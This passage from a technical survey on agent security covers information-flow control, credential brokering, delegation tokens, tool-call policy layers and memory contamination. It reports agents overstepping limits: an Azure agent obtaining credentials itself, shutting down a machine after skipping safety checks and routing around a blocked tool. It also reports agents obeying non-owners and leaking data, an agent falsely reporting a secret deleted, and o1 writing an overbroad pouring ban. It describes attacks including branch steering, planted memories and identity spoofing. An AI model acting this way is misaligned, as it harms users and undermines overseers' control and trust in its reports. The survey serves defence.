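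Peters-Gill and colleagues also split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, which may mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak to test newer models.

CaMeL's privileged model writes the program before the agent reads anything from outsiders, so the program gives an auditor a record of the steps that the user's request alone led to. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, uses the program to check rules that cover a whole run, for example that the agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident team approves. It translates the program into a model of every path the run could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes that path to the planner, which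 revises the program. CaMeLoT represents loops only approximately, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) exclude such revisions from their own system, arguing that a planner with feedback could keep changing an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. CaMeLoT gives its feedback before any tool has run, so the feedback contains no text from an attacker, but it could still help the planner find a gap in the rules.

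### When the plan depends on what the agent finds

A complete advance plan is hard to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the plan must be written before it's clear which windows or pop-ups will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for every situation it could predict. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The method kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

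An attacker can't add an action, but can influence which of these branches runs by deceiving the quarantined model about what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent it, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to. The researchers tested cross-checks between different views of the screen and between different models, but such checks are only probabilistic.

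In these cases, an auditor who compares the agent's actions with its plan finds no deviation. The log also has to contain each observation that determined which branch the agent took, so that someone can check whether it was correct.

### FIDES: hiding values until the agent needs them

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

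In the email case, the planner could have a quarantined model summarize the outside service's reply, then have the mail tool insert the summary into the email. The email's text would be untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient would remain trusted, and a policy can allow that combination.

Sometimes the planner needs to know what a variable contains before it can continue. It can open the variable, but then the whole context takes on the variable's label. FIDES also lets the planner ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker who controls the email can then influence only the yes-or-no answer, which a policy may permit.

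Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, though the benchmark's automatic scoring counted a few that the researchers dismissed after reviewing them by hand. The policy checks therefore provide the guarantee, while hiding data mainly helps the agent finish more tasks under those checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

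| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The averages across the four environments are about 84%, 42% and 50%. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, where the rules rarely interfered and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

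Some of the failures were refusals the policy was designed to produce. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. The policy treats genuine and forged bills alike when they arrive in the same kind of file.

The absence of successful attacks also depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. Their test shows that FIDES enforces correct labels, but not that a company would label its own data correctly.

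This matters more now that developers can use FIDES in their own products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. This version treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a tool that reads incoming email, an attacker's text would pass every check, and the log would record it as trusted.

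The Microsoft version records the labels and the policy decision for each call. In the email case, an investigator could see that untrusted text was in the agent's context when it tried to send the message, which an ordinary call log doesn't show. But an "untrusted" label alone doesn't identify which of several outside texts was responsible. CaMeL's tags are more useful for this because they record sources.

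### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to information-flow control, because in practice an agent without such checks would stop and ask a person before each consequential action. They therefore measured what share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete with no human approval. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and rules, so that the planner can look for a route that won't be blocked.

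PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which it then treats as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions.

Users may consider requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but each endorsement then covers more. A user who overlooks one planted line in the email has authorised any action that line leads to. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would notice and stop malicious actions, but human testers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. An investigator would at least need the exact text the user endorsed.

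### Labels that block too much

As an agent reads more, its label can only become more restrictive. *APPA* (2026) writes this as

L′ = L ∧ d ≤ L

L is the label of the run so far, d is the label of the new data, and a lower position in the order means more restrictions. The symbol ∧ combines labels as ⊔ did above, but with the order reversed. Under this formula the label can never relax, so a long run may end up unable to send anything to anyone, a problem known as *label creep*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label. The labels are then useless to an auditor as well, because they no longer distinguish between pieces of data.

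Girrens and Wang's SPA combines a complete advance plan with strict integrity and confidentiality checks. On AgentDojo, the checks cut successful attacks to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the integrity rules rejected plans in which a tool's output determined an important action. Much ordinary office work requires such plans, including paying the amount stated on an invoice.

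Better system design helps only partly. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems of different sizes and structures and found that the loss of usefulness depended strongly on how the components were connected and how the tools were distributed. No arrangement prevented it completely, so someone eventually has to remove or relax labels.

*Sightline* (2026) tries to identify which inputs affected a tool call, so that the call needs only their labels. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. A company would have to decide whether that miss rate is acceptable, because the strict method's main advantage was that it did not rely on estimates of which inputs mattered.

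Labels can also mislead auditors who use them as evidence of what influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 400 scenarios, in some of which outside content affected a later action. FIDES raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real influences, so it was wrong in almost half the scenarios. The false alarms arose mainly because FIDES treats a possible path from a source to an action as strong evidence of influence. It missed cases where the agent had reworded the content, reused it in a later session or let it affect a decision without copying it. NeuroTaint, the paper's own tracker, made 29 errors. These results don't contradict those of FIDES on AgentDojo, because FIDES was built to block risky calls rather than to explain past ones. But auditors should treat its labels as an incomplete list of possible influences.

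### Labels lost at outside services

A label exists only inside the system that maintains it. When the email agent sends customer data to the outside service, FIDES gives the reply the combined label of everything in the request, so the reply is labelled confidential. But the service might store the data and return part of it a week later in reply to a different request. That reply would get whatever label the company normally gives the service, which would no longer link the data to the customer.

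The company's policy also can't prevent anyone from forwarding the email once it reaches the partner's mail server. Labels on incoming mail can be wrong for a similar reason. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but note that someone may have shared it more widely.

Labels can disappear even between two agents that both use CaMeL. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for information from a database, then included the result in a written instruction to a third. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. The third treated its whole instruction as trusted, including an attacker's words from the database, and sent the data to an outsider. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if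 at least one tool returns untrusted data.

The repair gave each message between agents separate parts for instructions and data, and sent the tags along with the data. Successful attacks fell from 0.2% to zero, and the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Both agents have to use the same protocol, so the repair would not work with an outside service that ignores the tags.

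### Channels that nobody listed

Allowlists and labels apply only to channels that somebody has identified. If two agents install software from a shared package store that both can change, one agent can affect the other without sending a message that a policy could check.

An agent can also reveal information through its choice of actions. Suppose the email agent contacts the outside service only about customers with overdue accounts. Each request contains only a customer number that the service is allowed to see, so every call passes the permitted-flow rule, but the service can still work out who is behind on payments.

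FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove that it can enforce *explicit secrecy*, meaning that confidential data does not flow directly into anything an outsider can observe. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. It also excludes timing and the size of network messages, which are among the covert channels that worried Lampson. A stronger property, *non-interference*, would cover the choice of tools, but after reading anything confidential, the agent could make almost no calls that outsiders can observe. Costa and colleagues considered that too restrictive to be practical.

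The disclosure about overdue accounts would leave some evidence. Each request would appear in the call log as permitted, and an investigator could find the pattern by comparing the customer numbers with the payment records.

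## Permissions and identity: what an agent may do, and in whose name

A network rule can let the email agent reach the mail server, but the server still accepts or rejects each request, usually based on the credential attached to it. The same credential normally determines whose name appears in the server's log, so how a company issues credentials affects both what an agent can do and what an investigator can find out later.

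### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The developer of a conventional program can list those permissions in advance. An agent, however, chooses its steps while it runs. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how to apply the principle when an agent's actions aren't fully predictable.

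Operators can limit a credential by resource, task and time. A resource limit specifies the data or services the agent may use, such as one order's record. A task limit specifies what it may do, such as sending one reply. A time limit makes the credential expire, perhaps after ten minutes.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, recommend starting with limits on the resources an agent can access. Ordinary software can enforce read-only access to a folder, whereas a task such as drafting a financial report doesn't correspond to a fixed list of operations. They consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard, because a model may interpret "sensitive data" differently from its user. They propose that the user describe the limits in ordinary words, a model translate them into formal rules, and the user check the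 rules before they take effect. They leave open how reliably models can do the translation.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

If a password is inside the sandbox, every program there can use it, including scripts the agent has written and packages it has installed. The mail server's log then shows only that something with access to the password sent an email. The email may even have come from outside the sandbox, if someone copied the password.

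A *credential broker* avoids this by holding the credential outside the sandbox and supplying it only when a request needs it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a vault gives callers only a *handle*, which refers to the credential without revealing it.

Microsoft engineers describe a detailed version in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026). Their Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In an early test, its access token expired and the agent obtained a new credential by itself, which it saved for later use. Microsoft then moved the credentials behind a proxy, which works as follows:

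1. A program in the sandbox asks for a credential in its usual way and receives a handle.
2. The program sends its request with the handle attached, and the request goes to the proxy outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that the destination and operation match what the system authorised, and that nobody has used the handle before.
4. If everything matches, the proxy adds a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

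A stolen handle is therefore useless anywhere else. Each handle works only once, so an investigator with the proxy's records could also match each use of a credential to a single tool call.

The broker protects only the credentials it supplies. During one investigation, the Azure agent came across a secret in a customer's code and repeated it in its report. It also stored the secret in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

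### The same email in two logs

Suppose the email agent sends its message to the partner at 14:02. The table shows how a log might record this, first when all the company's agents share one service account and then when each run has its own identity.

| | Shared service account | Per-run identity |
|---|---|---|
| Account | support-mail | support-agent, run 212 |
| Acting for | Unknown | Ann, support team |
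| Task | Unknown | Tell partner the status of order 3391 |
| Permission | Send mail to anyone | Send one email to the partner |
| Credential expires | Never | 14:10 |
| Action | Email sent | Email sent |

An investigator who had only the first entry would have to work out from other records which agents and people were using the account at 14:02. With the second, the investigator can go directly to one run and the person who started it.

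Each limit also rules something out. Because the credential works only for the partner's address, nobody can have used it to email a competitor. It was not valid at 15:00, so an email the same agent sent then must have used another credential. The investigator can also compare the email with the task, which was to request the status of one order. A message containing a customer's full account history went beyond that.

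Neither entry records why the agent included the history. The second also depends on the system that issues the identities, and would name the wrong person if that system attached Ann's name to a run that Bob had started.

### Whose identity should an agent use?

The simplest option is for the agent to use Ann's login. The mail server then applies the permissions she already has, and the company doesn't have to set up another account. However, the agent can do everything Ann can, and the server's log may look the same whether she or the agent sent the email. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this *impersonation* and notes that outside services often can't detect it, for example when an agent operates a website through the user's browser.

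An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions than Ann. The company can revoke them without locking her out, and the log distinguishes the agent's actions from hers. But the agent's account may also have permissions that Ann lacks, and the account name alone doesn't show who requested the email.

Claude Cowork combines elements of both. It keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without revoking the user's credentials. Anthropic has not settled whether agents should generally have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend.

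Many online services use a standard called OAuth 2.0 to grant limited access. With it, someone can let an online calendar read their airline bookings without giving the calendar their airline password. According to *AI Identity*, OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that one program then calls one service. But an agent may act hours after the person has left and pass work through several services. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up either letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a broad, permanent key, and both make it harder to establish who acted.

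Extensions to OAuth address parts of this. One, CIBA, lets a user approve a request on a different device from the one that made it. Another, *on-behalf-of* delegation, produces a token that names both the user and the agent, so the mail server can record that the support agent sent the email for Ann.

### What a delegation token proves

South and colleagues propose a more complete version based on OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth to confirm who a user is. Ann first logs in to an identity provider, such as her company's login service, and registers the agent there. The agent's authority then depends on three tokens.

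| Token | Who controls it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The identity provider issues and signs it | Information about Ann |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's owner controls its keys | A unique identifier and, optionally, the agent's capabilities and limits |
| Delegation token | Ann issues and signs it | References to the other two tokens, the agent's permissions, and when they expire or how to revoke them |

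A service that trusts the identity provider can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for Ann, and that she has authorised the type of action it requests. If someone changed the permissions in the delegation token, Ann's signature would no longer match. The token can also contain an address for logging, so that outside services can record how the agent used its authority.

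A valid signature doesn't show that Ann understood the task. In Anthropic's exercise with stolen credentials, the employee had started the malicious task willingly and could have signed a valid token for it.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key does not prove who is physically operating an agent or whether someone has changed its code. It proposes a biometric check of the operator and a cryptographic proof that the expected program ran. Such a proof could expose a substituted program, but the correct program might still follow instructions in an attacker's text.

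The tokens also raise a privacy issue, because a central identity provider may be able to link a person's activities across many services. South and colleagues suggest digital credentials that let the user disclose only the facts a service needs, though these would take more work to deploy than existing login systems.

### From a user to a sub-agent

Suppose the email agent starts a second agent, called a *sub-agent*, to look up the order for it. If the sub-agent presents only its own credential, the database can't verify that the sub-agent's authority came from Ann.

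*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires the receiving system to check every link in the chain. Each party must explicitly authorise the next and may never pass on more permissions than it has. If S₀ is the set of Ann's permissions, S₁ the agent's and S₂ the sub-agent's, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

Ann may be able to read every customer record and send email. She allows the agent to read order 3391 and write to the partner, and the agent allows the sub-agent only to read the order. If the sub-agent tries to open an account history, the database should refuse, even though Ann could open it. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets a company restrict the length of the delegation chain.

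The chain records who passed authority to whom. An investigator would still need the messages between the agents to learn what the first agent asked the second to do.

### Identifiers that work across services

An OAuth token usually works for only one service. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. An ID contains a unique string and can include or link to other information, such as safety certificates, past incidents or the company running the system. If an instance starts others, their IDs can link back to it. An investigator who found a hundred sub-agents sending misleading messages could then trace them to the same original session.

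The recipient of an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the named issuer created it, and that it belongs to the instance using it. Encrypted connections protect the ID in transit, and the issuer's digital signature protects against forgery. The ID must also be bound to the instance's output, because otherwise an attacker could copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. Even then, the recipient has to trust the issuer. The proposal focuses on companies that run AI systems for others, but people who run their own agents could more easily leave the ID out.

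Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only under certain conditions, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Stronger identification makes anonymous abuse harder, but it can also expose whistleblowers and help attackers find valuable targets.

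Certificates attached to an ID need to be checked too. The 2025 paper cites TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

### The confused deputy

An agent can become a confused deputy, using its authority for someone who lacks it, even without a prompt injection. Suppose a junior employee can't open customers' account histories but can message an agent that can open them. The employee asks the agent for a history, the database accepts the agent's credential, and the agent passes on the result. The database enforced its rules correctly, but it checked only the agent's permissions and should also have checked the employee's.

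A company can prevent this by restricting each run to permissions that both the agent and the person asking have:

permissions for the run = agent's permissions ∩ caller's permissions ∩ permissions for the task

The ∩ symbol means that a permission must be in all three sets. The third set matters when an attacker uses planted text to influence the agent. Ann may read account histories and send email, so her permissions wouldn't stop the agent from disclosing a history, but limiting the task to one order would.

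Microsoft applies a similar rule to the Azure agent, which teams share. The environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. Before the model starts work, the caller's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available. Ordinary users can chat with the agent but can't change its shared behaviour, because an instruction they left behind could otherwise influence an administrator's later session.

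### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues show what can happen when an agent has to judge who may give it orders. In February 2026, they ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and persistent memory. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and a command line. The agents could edit any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

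Shapira and colleagues describe a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers used agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, who controlled its configuration, but other people could also message it. The paper describes eleven case studies and reports at least ten significant security breaches. Its aim was to show that such failures could happen, and it did not estimate how often they do.

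The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's communication channels. The results are therefore stronger evidence about agents without proper access controls than about products that have them.

Several agents obeyed people who weren't their owners:

- Mira and Doug ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a non-owner. They followed most such requests but refused to show their configuration files.
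- Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, followed by the full text of nine messages unrelated to that person.
- Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email. It later gave a non-owner the whole email, which also contained a bank account number and medical details.

The agents mostly carried out requests that didn't look harmful, whether or not the sender had authority to make them. A separate check of the sender's permissions could have prevented the email disclosures, however the request was worded.

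In another case, a non-owner asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash lacked a tool for this, so with the non-owner's approval it wiped its own local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the email still in the provider's mailbox. An auditor who relied on Ash's report would have concluded that the email no longer existed.

Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents were vulnerable to *identity spoofing*, in which someone pretends to be another person. They warn against treating a displayed identity as proof of authority. The sender's name in a chat message is only more text to the model unless the harness verifies the account behind it. A log that records the displayed name but no verified account identifier could lead an auditor to the wrong person.

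An agent can confuse identities even without an impostor. While two agents were comparing notes on Discord, one of them, Flux, mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. The confusion lasted about six minutes. The messages carried Flux's correct user ID, but the harness also needed to use that ID to mark which messages were the model's own.

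### Progent: checking each tool call

A *policy layer* is software between the model and its tools that allows or blocks each call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and it blocks any call that doesn't match a rule. The decision depends only on the call and the rules, whatever led the model to make the call.

In an example of how Progent works, a user asks an agent to complete the tasks listed in an email from Alice. A language model first writes a policy that permits the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack account, the model restricts posts to that account. One of the emails contains an attacker's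 instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, but Progent blocks the call because no rule permits the agent to send email.

An attacker's text might also deceive the model that updates the policy. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P, using a program called an SMT solver that can determine whether one set of rules is contained in another. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only if

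A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy may therefore remove permissions but not add any. Additions require approval, either from a person or through a setting the user chose in advance. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*. In their tests on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark described earlier, 6% of policy updates needed approval.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

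These results come from runs in which Progent approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. They therefore reflect how well the model wrote the policies more than how well monotonic confinement works. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Users who approve most prompts without much thought would probably get results closer to those with automatic approval.

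*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that it checks only tool calls, so an attacker could still influence the agent's written answers. A permitted call can also have harmful content. The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but allows any text. A similar rule for the email agent would let it send an account history to the partner. Preventing that would require checking the content or using labels like those in FIDES.

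An auditor could use the successive policies to see which calls the agent was allowed to make at each step. If the operator also records who approved each expansion, an investigator can find out when the agent gained the permission it later misused.

### AgentSpec: rules with triggers

Rules can also depend on the circumstances of a call. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the system checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the action or have a model review it.

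Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that wrote code, controlled household robots or drove simulated cars. They report that it prevented more than 90% of unsafe code from running and added only milliseconds of delay. The rules flagged 333 programs, but the researchers judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so about 17% of the interruptions were unnecessary.

In the robot tests, AgentSpec prevented all the hazardous tasks. The agent's completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test data, so the results show how well AgentSpec enforces suitable rules, but not how well a company would anticipate new risks.

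Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model from a sample of the cases caught 87.26% of risky code. Some rules were too specific; for example, they protected only the sensitive files named in the sample. For the robot, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a plant, in response to a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely.

### When a permitted action is wrong

Microsoft's Azure agent shut down a virtual machine that it had permission to shut down. Its instructions required five safety checks first, but the logging service failed after the third check. The agent went ahead based on its memory of a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe. Neither a limited credential nor a network rule would have prevented this, because the agent used a valid route to a permitted system.

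Microsoft now lets the agent read data on its own, requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard to assess each operation, the system it affects and whether the evidence for it is current. The guard would allow low-risk actions and send the rest to a person. This could reduce approval requests, but it would replace a simple rule with a judgement that might be wrong. The engineers give no figures for its effect on attacks or completed tasks.

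They also found that when a check blocked an action in one tool, the agent could still carry it out through another route that bypassed the check. They have since closed this gap, but it shows that an investigator can't conclude from a written policy alone that an action was impossible. The investigator also needs to know which routes the policy covered at the time.

### NIST's work on agent identity

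In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues also ask how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. They also aim for *non-repudiation*, meaning evidence strong enough that someone can't credibly deny an action later. The initial project covers agents inside organisations and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, which would be harder to identify.

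In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On October 27, it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses to a concept paper helped shape them. The principles cover use by consumers as well as organisations. They treat each agent as having its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. They also call for minimal, temporary permissions and for records that the agent can't alter.

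NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with detailed instructions. In November, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments on a rolling basis on the page for its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have used in place of "AI" since an executive order in September.

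## Persistent state: effects that outlast a session, and how to undo them

Microsoft's Azure agent relied on its memory of an earlier case when it shut down a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks. Permissions and network rules apply to an agent's current actions, but material it stored days ago can determine which actions it attempts.

### Where state survives

| Place | Example | How it reaches a later session |
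|---|---|---|
| Memory file | A note about a partner's access rights | The harness adds it to the prompt |
| Instruction file | Project rules, which some agents can edit, as in *Agents of Chaos* | The agent treats it as standing orders |
| Workspace | A script from an earlier task | The agent runs or copies it |
| Cache | A saved web page or software package | A later run gets the saved copy |
| Scheduled job | A report every Friday at 6 a.m. | It starts a new run with nobody present |
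| Outside database | A comment in a customer's record | A later query returns it |

Turning off an agent's memory feature removes only one of the ways its effects can outlast a session. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with agents whose system prompts gave them misaligned goals. When researchers disabled the memory tool, some of the agents passed those goals to later agents through shared files.

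### From Monday's message to Thursday's email

The support agent noted on Monday that a partner may receive full account histories, then emailed those histories on Thursday. Suppose a scheduled job tidied the memory file in between.

| Day | Event | What that run's trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent reads the partner's claim in a support ticket and saves a note: "Partner says it may receive full histories" | The ticket and the note |
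| Tuesday | The job shortens the note to "Partner may receive full histories" | Both versions of the note |
| Thursday | The agent loads the note and sends the email | The shortened note, the database query and the email |

Thursday's trace has no link to the ticket. Tuesday's job also restated the partner's claim as fact, so even someone who read the note on Thursday would have no reason to doubt it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term *memory laundering* for cases where summarising changes stored material that an agent later reuses.

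Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. An investigator also has to separate what influenced an action from what justified it. A false memory item can cause an action "while supporting nothing" (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent Traces to Trust*). The note explains why the agent sent the email, but only the ticket shows that nobody at the company had approved the disclosure.

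### One user's preference, another user's error

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for the accidental mix-ups between users mentioned earlier. For example, one user asks for last year's patient count and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition, so when a colleague who means the calendar year asks the same question, it gives the wrong count.

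The researchers wrote 34 harmless conventions of this kind. Each changed the meaning of a term, how the agent processed data (for example, by rounding costs), or the agent's procedure. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks from a different user, using only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention. They ran each pair three times, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, and counted how often the convention changed the result.

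Two of the datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain hospital records. The agent wrote queries for these databases and stored past questions with the code that had answered them. In the third, a simulated Slack workspace, the agent could see all users' earlier conversations.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a language model rewrote each interaction to remove personal preferences and local rules before the system stored it. If the model couldn't separate these from the reusable content, the system stored nothing.

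| Dataset | Contaminated results | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | 57% | 6% |

Rewriting worked well on conversations but left the stored code unchanged. If a user had defined "recent" as the past seven days, the model could delete that definition, but the code still selected seven days of records. The agent then copied the code for the next user. Conventions about procedure were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program.

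On eICU, almost all failures were wrong answers, which a user might never notice. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures.

These rates show that an agent often fails to recognise that a stored rule applies to only one person. They don't show how often contamination happens at work, because the researchers chose conventions that would cause errors and paired them with tasks where they would matter. Yang and colleagues suggest three safeguards, which they didn't test: recording which user and task each item came from, checking it again before another user's task relies on it, and writing new code from a cleaned description.

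Labels alone are unlikely to be enough if the model still decides which entries apply. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the system labelled each stored preference with its user and told the model that the current user's preferences took priority. Models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, still sometimes applied other people's preferences, such as a taste for business-class flights.

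### Planted memories

An attacker can exploit the same delay. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues in which an attacker used ordinary queries to plant records in a shared memory, and the records later affected other users.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested attacks that stayed in an agent's conversation, memory or skills until an unrelated request activated them. Leading agents were vulnerable to these attacks even when they resisted most attacks within a single request. Skills were the most vulnerable of the three. A company that tests its agent one request at a time could therefore overestimate the agent's resistance.

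*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* measured contamination across sessions in 20 models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, and found rates from 20% to 100%. The rate fell to zero when the planted content had no name attached. Persistence depended on the type of content, not the model's size. Models tended to correct false facts on their own when those facts conflicted with what they had learned in training. A model can't check a note about one partner's access rights this way, because it learned nothing about that partner in training.

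### Separate stores and labelled entries

The most direct remedy is to give each user and task a separate store. The harness chooses the store from the verified account, so a name typed in a message can't open someone else's. The memory security survey describes experiments with simulated users in which agents disclosed one user's data to another because they searched a common pool. Three measures each blocked this route:

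- dividing the pool by user
- filtering entries by owner during the search
- checking the owner of each result before the model received it

Complete separation also stops agents from reusing helpful material, such as a colleague's fix for a common error. A company can keep a shared store for such material and require approval before an entry moves there. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that writing to shared state should preserve or narrow an entry's scope and never silently widen it.

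Entries also need a record of their *provenance*, meaning where they came from. Monday's note might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | Partner says it may receive full histories |
| Source | Ticket 5120, message from the partner |
| Writer | support-agent, run 198 |
| Time | Monday, 10:07 |
| Scope | Ticket 5120 only |
| Integrity | Untrusted |

The harness should fill in every field except the text, since a model under an attacker's influence could enter a false source. When the tidying job shortens the note, the new entry has to list the old one as its source and keep its restrictions. The harness would then leave the note out on Thursday because the task concerns a different ticket. If it included the note anyway, a policy like those in FIDES could still block the email because untrusted text had influenced it.

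With these fields, an investigator can trace the email back to the ticket. They can also find every entry and action that drew on the ticket, then remove the bad material without deleting a week of useful notes. But a summary that combines a hundred notes inherits the restrictions of all of them, which is the label creep described earlier.

### What a snapshot restores

A *snapshot*, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. *Rollback* means returning the system to that state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares rollback across agent systems and finds three main types.

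| What the snapshot covers | Systems | What it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, progress and intermediate results | Files and running programs |
| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | Project files | Running programs and files elsewhere |
| Whole sandbox | E2B | Files, memory and running programs | Everything outside the sandbox |

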